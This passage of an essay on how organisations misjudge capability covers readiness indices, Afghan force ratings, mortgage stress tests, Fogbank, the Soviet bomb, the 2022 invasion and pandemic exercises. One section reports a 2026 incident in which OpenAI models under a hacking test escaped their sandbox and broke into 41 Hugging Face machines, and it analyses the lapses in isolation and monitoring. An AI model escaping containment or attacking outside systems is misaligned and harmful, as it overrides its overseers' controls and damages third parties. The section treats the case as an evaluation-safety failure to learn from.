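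New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries, but had no meaningful relation to it in islands. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland were among the four countries with the lowest mortality ratios in the study by Ledesma and colleagues. Islands can keep a virus out by closing their borders, but the index gave little weight to this ability. People writing indicators for a general outbreak could not have known that it would matter so much.

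Ledesma and colleagues point out that the makers of the index meant it as an inventory of resources and plans, not as a prediction of how countries would respond. That is fair to the makers, but readers of a ranking headed by the United States would expect the United States to cope well, and a government deciding where to spend money needs to know which items in the inventory save lives.

### When the unit could stand alone

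The United States rated Afghan soldiers and police because it wanted to know when its own troops could leave. From 2005, foreign mentors graded army battalions and police districts on a scale from 4 (lowest) to 1 (highest). American and NATO officials said a unit at level 1 should be capable of "independent operations". *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, was the first independent evaluation of the system.

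About 70 per cent of the measures on the police checklist, and half of those for the army, were counts of such things as staff and equipment. They could go badly wrong. One army battalion had places for 796 soldiers and 795 names on its rolls, which earned it the top grade for personnel. Only 469 soldiers were present for duty. The police in Bati Kot, a district with the top overall rating, had ten vehicles and three people who could drive them. A mentor in Kunduz province told the auditors, "If your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating." (CM stands for Capability Milestone, the name of the system.)

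Ratings could also understate a unit's capability. SIGAR heard of units that performed well without all their required supplies. In its reports to Congress, the Pentagon also gave the lowest grade to police units that nobody had assessed. It listed ratings for as many as 559 units, although mentors were assessing only 229 in March 2010.

The auditors followed the ratings over the year to January 2010. Of 51 army battalions that reached the top grade, 20 dropped by at least one level, as did 22 of 31 police districts. Eleven of those 20 battalions had regained the top grade by the end of the year. The auditors blamed the police downgrades on desertions, transfers and the departure of mentors, and there is good evidence for all three. But careless grading would produce the same pattern, because a unit that gets the top grade by mistake will probably get a lower one next time even if it hasn't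 changed. The comparison is also only between earlier and later ratings, so it shows that the top grade was unstable but doesn't directly show how the units fought.

The clearest case is the police district of Baghlan-e Jadid, which reached the top grade in August 2008 and held it for nine months. The mentors then left, as the programme intended, and the assessments stopped. In February 2010, officials told SIGAR that insurgents had overrun the district, and one thought its police force barely functioned. The coalition's summary still listed it at the top grade in March. Afghan commanders also had a reason to avoid the top grade, because a unit that earned it would lose some or all of the foreigners who brought supplies, money and protection.

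The coalition had already ordered a new system, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, in April 2010. In 2011 it renamed the highest grade from "independent" to "independent with advisors". According to testimony by the US Government Accountability Office in 2012, it also lowered the staffing and equipment required for that grade from 85 to 75 per cent of the authorised level. More units then reached the highest grade, partly because the requirements were lower. In 2013 the coalition replaced that system too, with one that dealt mainly with larger formations. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014), a news report on a later SIGAR audit, reports that Afghan forces would have to rate themselves as foreign troops went home, and that the Pentagon had no plan for checking the results. From 2017 the American command in Kabul kept many of its assessments secret. Readers had no common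 scale for judging whether a given unit was better in 2016 than in 2010.

In August 2021 the Taliban captured nearly every provincial capital in ten days and entered Kabul on the 15th. The government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police. In *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction concluded that the most important cause was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors while the Afghan forces still could not sustain themselves. Afghan aircraft, for example, depended on foreign mechanics.

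A unit that fought well with advisers and air support did have a capability under those conditions, and the later top grade explicitly mentioned the advisers, so the collapse was not simply a failure of the ratings. The mistake was to treat success with support as evidence of how the unit would fight without it. Willingness to fight also mattered. A garrison that expects its neighbours to surrender has little reason to fight on alone, and counting its rifles does not measure that expectation. The collapse does show that official strength was a very poor guide to what the force could do unaided, which the ratings were supposed to assess. Assessments of Russia's army before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine raise some of the same problems.

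### Twenty-four passes and a rescue

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that the US Congress set up to support home lending. They buy or guarantee mortgages, so they bear the loss when homeowners stop paying. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a stress test every quarter to check whether they had enough capital (their own money, which absorbs losses) to survive ten bad years.

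Despite its name, the test was closer to a readiness rating than to a trial, since nothing happened to the companies while it ran. The regulator, OFHEO, used a statistical model to estimate how many of the mortgages they already held would default, based on factors such as each loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house. It assumed that house prices would move as they had in Texas and neighbouring states after 1984, then added up ten years of projected losses and compared the total with the companies' capital. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

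Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They first tested the default model using the actual future path of house prices and interest rates, which the regulator could not have known, and it still did badly. For the end of 2007, the model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5 per cent, but the actual rate was about 2 per cent.

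OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 per cent of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 it was about sixteen times as likely. The law required OFHEO to disclose the whole model, which it had published in an official journal, so any change would have meant a cumbersome procedure. Frame and colleagues suggest that this was part of the reason OFHEO did not update the model.

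The crisis scenario in the test was also too mild. House prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to default, and then fell 11 per cent from their peak, compared with almost 18 per cent in the real crash. Frame and colleagues are more critical of the early rise than of the size of the fall. They don't regard the smaller fall as a flaw in itself, because a regulator that prepared for every conceivable crash would make lending very expensive.

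With fresh data and no hindsight, OFHEO's own model would have given about nine months' warning of the rescue. The legal minimum for this kind of risk was 45 cents of capital for every $100 guaranteed. The model's capital requirement did not exceed that minimum until the third quarter of 2008, the quarter of the rescue. With fresh data, it would have done so in the last quarter of 2007. By the time of the rescue, the requirement would have reached $1.70, or $3.70 if the model had also included factors such as local unemployment and borrowers' credit scores. If this fullest version had also used the actual path of house prices, its requirement would have exceeded the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, but that result depends largely on hindsight because nobody knew the path in 2006.

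Frame and colleagues point out that even the improved versions implied, strangely, that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all. The test covered only loans already on the books, so it left out any the companies would buy later, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Including future loans would have meant guessing how many the companies would buy and how risky they would be, and government auditors had advised against this as too speculative.

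All twenty-four passes came from the same unrevised model, and house prices were rising for most of that period. The passes showed only that the companies kept meeting the standard, because no crash had yet tested whether the standard was adequate.

### How a rating comes apart from what it rates

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that organisations often survive by copying the visible features of capable organisations, such as laws, departments and plans, and so receiving the trust and money that capable organisations get. They call this isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless snakes survive in a similar way, because they have the same coloured bands as venomous ones and predators leave them alone. The word "isomorphic", meaning "of the same shape", comes from earlier work by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell on why organisations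 in one field become similar.

This can happen without anyone intending fraud. Suppose a foreign donor funds health ministries according to their readiness ratings. The donor can read their plans but has never seen them run a campaign. A director who spends her budget on a better plan raises her ministry's rating and gets more money the next year. Another director spends the same amount on letting drivers practise the delivery routes, which makes his ministry more capable but doesn't change its rating. After a few years, the ministries that are good at writing plans will have the largest budgets.

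If this account is right, ratings should be least reliable where outsiders reward a good score and cannot easily see the work. It fits the vehicles without drivers in Bati Kot well, but explains only part of what happened there, because the threat of losing mentors gave units a reason to stay below the top grade. It fits the mortgage companies poorly. Their reported capital was mostly real, although Fannie Mae had to correct its early accounts, and Frame and colleagues found that standards for the loans the companies bought had loosened only modestly. The main problem was that borrowers and house prices changed while the formula stayed the same.

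Relying on public documents can also make a rating too high or too low. A published plan gets the same credit whether or not anyone can carry it out. A team that has handled outbreaks for twenty years without writing much down gets little credit for its tacit knowledge. Ledesma and colleagues acknowledge that the index may miss capacities that nobody has published.

Mimicry is easy to diagnose after a failure but much harder to prove beforehand. Copying is also sometimes a sensible start, since a new agency needs an organisation chart before it has any experience, and it may later learn to work as the chart describes. A fairer test is whether performance on ordinary work rises with the score. If a ministry's rating climbs from 40 to 70 in three years while the share of children it vaccinates stays the same, the donor should suspect that it has been paying for paperwork rather than capability.

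### Posting letters to nobody

Another way to grade a government is to give it a small job and see whether it does it. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer posted letters to nonexistent businesses in 159 countries, ten to each country, spread over its five largest cities. Each envelope had a US return address, and all the countries had signed an international postal convention that required them to send such letters back. The economists counted how many came back.

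About 59 per cent of the letters came back within a year, and 35 per cent within three months. Twenty-one countries, including Norway and Japan but also Algeria and Uruguay, returned every letter, while 16, including Russia and Cambodia, returned none. Richer countries generally did better, and the results tended to agree with other measures of government quality.

The design avoids much of what went wrong with the ratings. Every country got the same task, and the postal workers did not know they were being tested, so they had no reason to behave differently. Countries got credit only for letters that came back, however well written their postal laws were. Returning a letter also takes little money or advanced technology, and no difficult decisions. If an organisation cannot get its staff to do this, there is reason to doubt that it could get them to do something harder.

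Ten letters are a small sample, though. If all ten come back, and each is an independent trial, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true return rate is above about 74 per cent. If none comes back, the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The letters are not fully independent either, because two letters to the same city may pass through the same sorting office, where one bad supervisor or a strike could lose both. The experiment is therefore better at showing broad patterns across many countries than at ranking two neighbours.

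Returning letters is also only a proxy for nearly everything that people want to know about a government. The quality of a postal service may be a poor guide to the quality of the police, or of a health ministry in an epidemic. The United States was one of only four countries to return every letter within three months, although its letters had the shortest distance to travel. It still did poorly in the pandemic for a country of its income. One country proves little, but this case illustrates that doing an easy task well does not guarantee success at a hard one.

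The count's most awkward limit is that it mixes ability with willingness, as a count of completed tasks does for a model that often refuses. Clerks who return few letters may be unable to read the Latin alphabet, or they may seldom bother to try. Leadership affects both, and a new postmaster who checks the undelivered mail every Friday could double the rate without hiring anyone. The cause hardly matters to a customer who wants a letter back, but it matters a great deal to someone predicting performance in an emergency, when staff may try much harder than usual or may stay at home. Researchers could help to separate the explanations by sending a second batch of letters, after telling the postal managers that someone would be counting and offering a reward for each return. If returns then jumped to 95 per cent, that would show the staff had already been able to do the work.

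## Case histories of misjudged capability

Comparing ratings with results across many countries shows how well the ratings predict, but single cases show more about how people went wrong. In two of the four cases below, an organisation misjudged itself. An American agency had to make a warhead material again after a long gap, and an AI company relied on a test environment to contain its own models. In the other two, Western analysts misjudged foreign countries. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and in 2022 they overestimated Russia's army and underestimated Ukraine's.

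### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The United States made the material in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

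According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency identified Fogbank at the start as one of the highest risks to the programme. The material was difficult to make, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production buildings were gone, apart from a pilot plant that could make small amounts.

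The agency had a sensible plan for dealing with this. It would open a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to practise before full production. During construction, staff would try out the process at the pilot plant. The agency would also look into a substitute that was easier to make.

The factory opened about a year late. Its schedule had no slack, nobody had built a new manufacturing plant on that site for thirty years, and the agency and its contractor disagreed about the safety rules. The manager of the W76 programme raised the alarm when the March date passed, but had no authority over the building work. The pilot plant ran until 2003, when the agency moved the funding to other weapons. Funding resumed in 2004, and staff then learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than the agency had planned.

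The agency decided against a substitute early on. It had some good reasons. Computer models could not yet show that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. But GAO reports that the agency was also confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The agency had warned that this kind of reasoning often fails in its own review of an earlier refurbishment, which ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget.

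In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost the agency $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

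Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the warhead's nuclear design, explained the fault in its own journal in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret* summarises the article. The new team had reconstructed the process from old records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original, but the material needed one of the impurities to work properly. The original makers had never recorded that the impurity mattered or controlled its amount, because their cruder purification happened to leave enough behind. Once the new team understood this, they added the impurity and monitored the amount.

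GAO wrote that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's response, which denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to produce the material. The agency attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting up a complex process, though it admitted that the retirements had made this harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

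Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, notes in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had cited the lost ability to make Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads. The group thinks the recovery of that ability shows that the existing programmes were good enough.

If "recipe" means the written instructions, the agency's denial may be true. It had enough records to work from, but following them gave the wrong result. Los Alamos nevertheless called its article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". That title may overstate what the old team knew, since nobody seems to have understood the role of the impurity in the 1980s. Tacit knowledge is usually something a retired technician could at least demonstrate. Here the old equipment and methods had produced the right result without anyone knowing why, so interviewing every former worker might not have helped, though more trial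 production probably would have.

The agency's misjudgement was fairly small. It expected to take about seven years and took eight, and $69 million was a little over 2 per cent of its 2009 estimate of $3.1 billion for the W76 programme. It correctly judged that it could make Fogbank but underestimated how long that would take. GAO points out that the factory opened a year late and the warhead was late by the same amount, and it blames poor management of a known risk. That explanation may be slightly too simple, because a team with an extra year would still have had to find the impurity. But the agency had set aside two years of practice to find such problems.

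### A sandbox that failed

A developer that wants to know how well a model can break into computers has to let it try. The test normally runs in a sandbox, a set of machines that should be cut off from the outside world. Keeping the model there is an organisational capability that depends on how engineers set up the network and on whether anyone watches the model and can stop the test in time.

In 2026 OpenAI learned that it was worse at judging in advance what its models could do than it had assumed. Between 11 and 13 July, models in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

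The first sign of trouble had come much earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May, and that a team at OpenAI noticed. The other dates come from their article, Avcioglu's, and software developer Simon Willison's account of the first disclosures. Willison wrote his account, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the day after OpenAI admitted that the models were its own.

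| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models reach the internet and an OpenAI team notices | 0 |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing which model was behind it | 51 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 56 |
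| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | 92 |

OpenAI first noticed something suspicious six days after the break-in ended, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It told the public two days later. According to Metz and Stone, the models did much of the work within 13 hours, so monitoring that takes days to detect an attack could help with repairs but could not have prevented the damage.

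The 46 days before the break-in are harder to excuse. OpenAI had direct evidence in May that its isolation could fail, yet it kept running tests that relied on that isolation. The company later conceded, while acknowledging that it was speaking with hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Software testers see odd behaviour all the time, and an investigator who knows the outcome will naturally pick out the signs that pointed to it.

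Isolation also has to be good enough for the particular model inside. A sandbox that had held every earlier model might not hold one that was better at finding flaws, and there was public evidence that models were improving at this. Willison describes *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 problems published in May, which OpenAI and other companies helped to run. In each problem, a model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. GPT-5.4 solved 54 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. A model would need much the same skills to break out of a sandbox, so a developer that underestimates its model will tend to overestimate its isolation as well.

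OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to see how far the models could go. This is good elicitation, but it left the sandbox, and whoever was watching it, as the main protection for everyone outside. Avcioglu reports that OpenAI stressed how different these conditions were from its normal production environment. That difference may reassure its customers, but it is little evidence that the isolation was adequate, and isolation matters most in this kind of test.

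A long run of tests without a known escape would have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because a developer may never learn that a model reached the internet if it did nothing conspicuous there. The ministry, by contrast, finds out when its vaccine fails to arrive. Thirty tests with no detected escape would put the same upper limit on the failure rate as the ministry's thirty campaigns, about 10 per cent, but only if the developer would have detected every escape. If it would have detected only half, the limit rises to 19 per cent.

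After the incident, OpenAI promised tighter network restrictions, more isolated test environments and better monitoring. The effect of these inputs will depend on how they work together against models more capable than those of July.

### The Soviet bomb that came early

Foreign states are also hard to assess because they hide much of what outsiders want to see. By the summer of 1948, American intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953.

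The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather aircraft over the northern Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the test. On 20 September the Central Intelligence Agency issued a memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The people who wrote it had apparently not heard about the debris. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

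The error in the "earliest possible" date is more serious than the one people usually remember, which is the error of nearly four years in the most likely date. An estimate of the most likely date can miss even when the reasoning behind it is sound. But calling a date the earliest possible rules out anything sooner, and the test came about ten months before that date.

The supposed limit was based largely on uranium supply. The United States and Britain had been buying up the best-known supplies, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union had too little ore to make a bomb quickly. An estimate of ore supply sets an upper bound only if the analysts know about every source. Soviet teams had found about a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. A leading Soviet physicist later said this had saved about a year. The Soviet Union was also willing to mine very poor ore, at great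 human cost.

Soviet designers also had help from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was nearly a copy. Even so, their crash programme took four years from August 1945, somewhat longer than the American project that had begun in earnest in 1942. The spies' information probably helped most by showing that the design would work, so Soviet leaders could commit to enormous factories before testing anything.

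In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, told the secretary of war that any nation with good technical resources could catch up with America's work on the atomic bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought it might take twenty. The first Soviet test, in 1949, was closer to the estimate of Bush and Conant, who had less faith in secrecy than Groves did. But when estimates range from three years to twenty, one of them is likely to be close, and we can't tell from a single case whether Bush and Conant had better judgement or better luck.

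The underestimate left American leaders with less time to think than they had expected. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered work to continue on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

Western analysts badly overestimated Russia's military before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, though many of them foresaw the attack. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, studied 181 published pieces, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets, and found a consensus that Russia would win quickly. The Economist suggested that Russian troops might reach Kyiv as easily as American troops had reached Baghdad in 2003. Russian troops never took Kyiv, and by early April they had withdrawn from the area around it. The study covers only unclassified work, but testimony to Congress suggests that the intelligence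 agencies made similar errors.

The figures in common use made Russia look overwhelming. It had about 900,000 troops on active duty to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. But the historian Hew Strachan points out in his foreword to the study that Russia had gathered only about 175,000 troops on the border, fewer than Ukraine's active force, and that they had to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The figures also left out how hard Ukrainians would fight for their own country and how much their army had learned from eight years of war in the east.

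Russia's recent record was impressive too. It had taken Crimea in 2014 and had since fought successfully in Syria. Strachan argues that because Ukraine did not resist in Crimea, the Russian army went untested and looked more capable than it was. Both successes came under conditions very different from a war against a large army that had been preparing for years.

Better evidence about Ukraine was available. American, British and Canadian teams had helped to train its soldiers since 2014. According to Strachan, the British government filed its trainers' reports as routine records of defence cooperation and never passed them up for use in assessing Ukraine's readiness for war. Cohen and O'Brien found that dissenting views often came from people who were not Russia experts, such as retired officers who had taken part in the training. These officers had probably seen abilities that a count of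 tanks does not measure. But trainers have their own reasons to think well of their pupils, and Western mentors in Afghanistan had given high ratings to units that soon lost those ratings.

The misjudgement did harm before the war started. One article in Foreign Policy in January 2022 argued that there was little point in sending Ukraine weapons if it would lose within days. Cohen and O'Brien believe that this pessimism restricted aid before the invasion and delayed advanced weapons afterwards. An ally that receives no help because others think it weak will be weaker than it could have been, so such an underestimate can partly make itself true.

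*Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), by Peter Rutland, a political scientist at Wesleyan University, is a reply to the study. Rutland accepts much of the study but repeats the complaint that it was meant to discredit people who opposed full support for Ukraine. Even if it was, the forecasts it quotes would be no more accurate. He also presents the study as an attempt to explain why analysts misread Putin's intentions, although it is mainly about what the two armies could do.

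The more substantial objection in Rutland's article comes from the political scientist Paul Poast, who argues that wars, including the one in Ukraine, are always hard to predict. Bettina Renz, an expert on the Russian military, also thinks it unrealistic to expect more accurate forecasts of how a war will go. If they are right, the analysts' main fault was overconfidence. Cohen and O'Brien criticise that too, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) summarises an earlier defence of the analysts, according to which O'Brien raised important questions about how people assess military power but misjudged the experts on Russia.

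Rutland's article cites Richard Ned Lebow of King's College London, who found that countries lost 80 per cent of the wars they started after 1945. Had the analysts started from that figure, they would have needed strong evidence to forecast an easy Russian victory. The figure depends on what counts as losing, however. The forecasts that Kyiv would fall quickly were wrong, but Russia still held 18 per cent of Ukraine in October 2024, and Rutland thinks that historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended there.

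It is also possible that Russia's army was about as capable as analysts thought but had a terrible plan. Its columns advanced along several routes at once, apparently expecting little resistance, and the same troops might have done much better if their commanders had expected a serious fight. This distinction between competence and performance is a serious one, but a defender of the forecasts could invoke it after almost any defeat. And if the same leaders would plan any other large invasion, the quality of their planning is part of the capability that the analysts were trying to judge.

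### The judgements that nobody writes about

All four cases appear here because somebody's judgement was wrong, so they cannot show how often such judgements are wrong. Suppose governments and companies made 1,000 judgements of capability and 20 were badly wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. A writer looking for case histories would find the same 20 stories if there had been only 40 judgements, an error rate of 50 per cent.

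Collections of failures can mislead about causes for the same reason. Suppose 100 factories restart an old production line and 10 fail. The manager had said "we have done it before" in 8 of the 10 failures and in 72 of the 90 successes. The failure rate is then 10 per cent both for managers who said it (8 of 80) and for those who did not (2 of 20), so the statement does not help predict failure. Someone who had read only about failures such as Fogbank might still distrust any manager who made it.

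The National Interest reports that an appendix to Cohen and O'Brien's study describes three earlier misjudgements, about Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, Italy's entry into the Second World War in 1940 and the Iraqi army that faced American troops in 1990. These cases alone can't show what sets bad military forecasts apart, because that requires comparing them with wars that went much as people expected.

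Some misjudgements of capability go unnoticed because the organisation meets its deadline by luck. The audit that criticised the agency over Fogbank also covered the B61 bomb, which the same agency finished refurbishing on schedule in November 2008. GAO found that the agency had planned to reuse a critical plastic, discovered that it did not work under all the required conditions, and then failed to make a replacement. The agency met its date only because the military dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic, some decommissioned bombs could supply more of it, and the government cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Anyone who looked only at the completion dates would have concluded that the agency had misjudged its capability on the W76 but not on the B61.

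A single case can still refute a general claim. Fogbank shows that an organisation can fail to make something on time even if it has made it before and kept records of the process. The summer's events at OpenAI show that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models in a sandbox. To find out how often either happens, someone would have to record judgements of capability in advance and then follow up all of them, including the ones that proved right.

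## Exercises, work samples and other partial attempts

People who cannot try a whole task beforehand can often try part of it, though the Fogbank team used its pilot plant less than it had planned. A partial attempt is usually better evidence than an inventory, because somebody has to do some of the work. But people may still fail at a part of the task that they could not safely try beforehand.

### Three physicists and a library

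In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources alone. Both had recently finished their doctorates, and neither had worked on weapons. American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country would get nuclear weapons next, and the laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to learn how hard that country might find the design.

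The laboratory tried hard not to help the physicists by accident, according to documents put online by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical support, but they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back.

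The laboratory had expected the project to last a year, but it lasted three and took about three person-years of work. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden toured government agencies giving briefings before James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

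This result is evidence against the view that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, since none of the three had trained under a weapons designer. It doesn't refute that view, because nobody built the weapon and experts had to judge the design without a test. The physicists also had good computers and reliable answers to their questions, which a small country might lack. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

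The experiment may have made the task look harder than it was, because the physicists chose the more difficult of two approaches. They did so partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

The larger gap is the work the physicists did not have to do. They assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, workshops and explosives plants. An appendix to their report estimated that facilities for producing the nuclear material would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. If "several hundred" means 300, the whole design took 1 per cent as much labour as one year of production. A real country would also have had to recruit those people, keep the project secret and detect bad batches of material.

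Nautilus concludes that access to nuclear material was the limiting factor, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It showed that design need not be the obstacle, but it could not show which of the remaining stages would be, because the physicists had assumed that all of them could be completed. Iraq's later difficulties suggest that a lack of skill can be an obstacle in those stages too.

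We also can't check the result by counting nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Some countries were unable to build a bomb, but others could have and chose not to.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

The physicists carried out one stage of a task for real, while governments preparing for emergencies usually simulate a much larger part of the task. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Most worked from their usual desks by telephone and email, and ministers attended simulated crisis meetings. In the scenario, the disease was in its seventh week and could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

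Public Health England's official report, *Annex B*, found that British preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on what their staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu, and those staff were leaving.

This was a good forecast. The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) reports that the public inquiry into COVID-19 found the health service had "coped with the pandemic, but only just". It had started with too few beds and many staff vacancies, and at first did not have enough protective equipment.

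Cygnus began in week seven, when it was too late to try to stop the outbreak from spreading, so it could not show how well the country would do that. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The government said in its defence that it had not designed Cygnus for other kinds of pandemic or for working out how to prevent widespread transmission, according to Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary business, *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). That defence is fair to the people who ran the exercise, but someone had decided which part of the task was worth rehearsing.

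British officials had discussed the missing part eight months earlier. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. Participants talked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They asked for a test that laboratories could scale up and for a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign these actions to anyone, and nobody finished the work on quarantine. According to the Inquiry, nobody in the department or at Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

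Other findings were clear but still led to little. The government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 of Cygnus's recommendations and acted on each. The Inquiry found that 14 of the 22 lessons remained incomplete in June 2020. Both can be true, since a department can start on a recommendation without finishing it. The board responsible for the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Inquiry that the existence of this structure had reassured him.

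The American case looks similar, but the failure there is easier to excuse. In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The scenario was again influenza, this time forecast to kill 586,000 Americans. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no means of giving tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them. The country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and states did not know how to request supplies.

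The report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. In GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), officials from HHS and the federal emergency agency said they had no chance to fix the problems before the pandemic. Five months is very little time to change laws and build factories, but the same trouble with coordination and sharing information had recurred throughout the previous decade. GAO counted 74 exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019, and found this pattern in the 19 reports it examined, which covered exercises and real outbreaks. GAO did not choose those reports at random, so they show that the problems were not new but not how common they were.

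Crimson Contagion also began late, 47 days after the first American case in the scenario, when HHS had already declared an emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The equivalent date in 2020 was about 7 March, when much of the damage was already under way. The Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that the early federal response had not reflected the severity of the crisis. Its members were political opponents of the administration they were judging, but the exercise can't be used to rebut their conclusion, because its participants never had to decide whether a few distant cases mattered.

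| Weakness | Did an exercise reveal it? | What officials did before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: hospitals and social care could not expand | Yes, Cygnus | Left much of the planning unfinished |
| UK: no emergency law ready | Yes, Cygnus | Drafted a bill, which the government adapted in 2020 |
| UK: no plan for quarantining large numbers | Yes, Alice | Put the work on hold |
| UK: no rehearsal of lockdown or mass contact tracing | No | Nothing |
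| US: HHS lacked authority and money to lead | Yes, Crimson Contagion | Nothing; they had about five months |
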